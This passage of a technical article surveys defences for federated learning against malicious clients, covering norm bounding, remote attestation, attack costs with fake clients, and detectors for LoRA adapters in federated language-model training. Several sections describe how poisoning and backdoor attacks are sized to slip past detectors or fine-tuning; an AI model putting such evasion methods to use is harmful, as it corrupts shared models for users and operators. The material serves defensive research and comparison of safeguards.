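The system depends on clean data that resemble the devices' data. In the main tests, the auditor's data came from the same collection as the devices' data and had a similar mix of classes. When each device had only two classes, accuracy fell below 60% even without an attack, compared with 79.5% under a milder imbalance. The system also depends on an honest auditor. Zhang and colleagues suggest averaging the scores of several auditors as a safeguard, but each additional auditor would need its own copy of the updates.

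### Checking the client's software

The server can check how clients produced their updates instead of inspecting the updates themselves. With remote attestation, a device records which program ran during training and sends a report that the server can verify. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) describes a test with Raspberry Pi 5 boards as clients. Recording increased running time moderately and memory use slightly, and the increase in running time was larger for models with more parameters.

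This stops attackers who replace the training program, including those who scale up their updates or flip the signs. It does not stop label flipping, because a client with mislabelled data runs the correct program. It also moves the work from the server to every client in every round.

### Whether a heavy detector pays

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) that most operators do not need the resource-intensive methods. They estimate that in a fleet of thousands to billions of phones, an attacker can realistically control at most 0.1% of clients by changing their data, and at most 0.01% by taking over their software. Taking over a phone means buying and unlocking one for about $25, or running a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) that antivirus software does not detect. The attacker must also keep the malicious code compatible with each new version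 of the app. Published attacks often assume that 25% of clients are compromised, which for a keyboard app with a billion installations would be 250 million phones.

With 100 clients per round, an attacker who controls 0.01% of the fleet appears in one round in 100, and one who controls 0.1% appears in about one in ten, so most rounds contain no attacker.

Their preferred defence is norm bounding, in which the server shortens any update longer than a fixed limit and then averages. It can process each update as it arrives, so it needs no more memory than plain averaging. On three datasets with up to 1% of clients malicious, untargeted attacks lowered accuracy by less than one point. Without an attack, norm bounding matched plain averaging on unevenly distributed CIFAR-10 data at 86.6%, while Krum reached only 46.9%. Limiting how much data each client may contribute also worked well against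 mislabelled data. Their case is strongest in large rounds, because with 5,000 clients, which they give as the upper end in practice, a server that compares complete updates would hold 220 GB in the running example and compute 137 trillion subtractions.

The paper's evidence for norm bounding is stronger than its evidence for plain averaging, which it also calls highly robust. Its introduction reports that compromising 0.01% of clients cut plain averaging's accuracy on FEMNIST from 83.4% to 73.4%, but its results section reports a loss of about two points. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients malicious, norm bounding lost up to five points, while MultiKrum and the trimmed mean, which need more computation, lost none.

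Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) point out in *Fake or Compromised?* that an attacker can create fake clients instead of taking over real ones, which complicates the earlier estimate of compromise rates. They accept that apps such as Google's keyboard keep fake clients out, but systems built on third-party software may not. In the attack they propose, the attacker takes over a few real clients, trains an image generator on those clients' data, and uses the generated images to craft convincing updates for many fake clients.

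They tested it on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients, assuming that a hijacked device costs $1 and that one in 100 devices has the target app. The table shows results with norm bounding when 10% of clients are malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues reached 86.6% accuracy without an attack in a similar setup.

| Malicious clients | Cost of the attack | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 112 fake | $112 | 52.5% |
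| 3 real, 108 fake | $300 | 46.2% |
| 5 real, 106 fake | $500 | 44.8% |
| 100 real | $10,000 | 41.7% |

The two studies agree that norm bounding fails when there are many attackers, but they differ on how easily that many can get in. This depends on the size of the fleet and on who can join. At $25 a phone, controlling 1% of the clients costs $250 million in a fleet of a billion and $2,500 in a fleet of 10,000. Where anyone can sign up, stricter registration is probably a better investment than a detector. Shejwalkar and colleagues make a similar point about providers that let in millions of fake accounts.

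Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, so their results may not hold for backdoors. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) defeated 13 existing defences using one to four malicious clients out of 20. They argue that detectors and robust aggregation stop backdoors that move an update far from the honest ones, while fine-tuning the combined model on clean data erases backdoors that move it only a little. If the server uses only one of these two kinds of defence, an attacker can choose a change of a size that it misses. In their tests, no attack succeeded against the three best combinations of both kinds.

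The fine-tuning takes little computation, since one pass over the 2,000 clean images would take 12 seconds on the Jetson. But the operator needs those images, and they have to resemble the clients' data.

Their attacker is also unusually strong because it sees every honest update before sending its own. Chen and colleagues consider this impractical with phones, because the attacker would have to wait for the slowest honest client and might miss the deadline. Some published attacks also assume that a client takes part in five rounds in a row. Chen and colleagues calculate that if the server picks 10% of clients per round, a given client has a one in 100,000 chance of being picked for five particular rounds in a row. Such attacks are more plausible in a group of 20 organisations that all train in every round.

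Chen and colleagues attribute the low adoption of defences to their complexity, computing demands and need for extra infrastructure. The three platforms in their survey that offer a defence, from IBM, Alibaba and the Flower project, all offer Krum, one of the more computationally demanding rules.

A detector needs more computing resources as the number of clients per round grows, but it is often needed most when there are few clients. Twenty hospitals send 880 MB per round, which even a Raspberry Pi can hold, and one compromised hospital has 5% of the weight. A detector is easy to justify there if a backdoor could harm patients. For millions of verified phones, norm bounding and a limit on each client's data are a better choice than a detector.

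An operator of a large fleet who still wants a detector can run it on stored surrogate vectors after the round closes. Some malicious updates will then reach the model, but the model usually recovers from label flipping soon after the attackers leave.

### Adapters make updates smaller

All of these requirements would be much higher for large language models if clients sent complete updates. An update for a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 28 GB, which takes almost eight hours to upload at 1 MB/s, and 100 such updates take up 2.8 TB. Clients therefore often train only an adapter, a small set of added parameters, and leave the rest of the model frozen.

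The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W + B·A

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so together they contain 65,536. Adapting two such matrices in each of 32 layers gives 4.2 million parameters, or 17 MB. A phone can upload that in 17 seconds, and 100 updates take up 1.7 GB, less than half as much as in the running example.

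The detector can use even less of each adapter. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) describes a small classifier that reads only the B matrices from the model's first layer. In the example above, these contain 65,536 numbers per client, or 26 MB for 100 clients. The operator trains the classifier on labelled benign and malicious adapters before federated training starts, then leaves it unchanged. Detection therefore needs little computation during federated training, but the classifier may miss new kinds of attack, and it ignores any changes to A or to later layers.

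*FedLNS* (2026) describes a detector that needs no labelled attacks, clean server data or separate training. It uses the layer-normalisation parameters, which rescale the signals inside the network. In a 7-billion-parameter model with two normalisation steps per layer and one at the end, these come to about 266,000 numbers, or 1 MB per client. The detector targets clients that falsify the words a model should learn to predict. It suits clients that train the whole model, because those that train only LoRA adapters usually leave these parameters frozen and would all send the same values.

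Adapters save much less of the client's computation, because the client still has to run every training example through the whole frozen model. A false alarm therefore wastes almost as much energy as it would without adapters.
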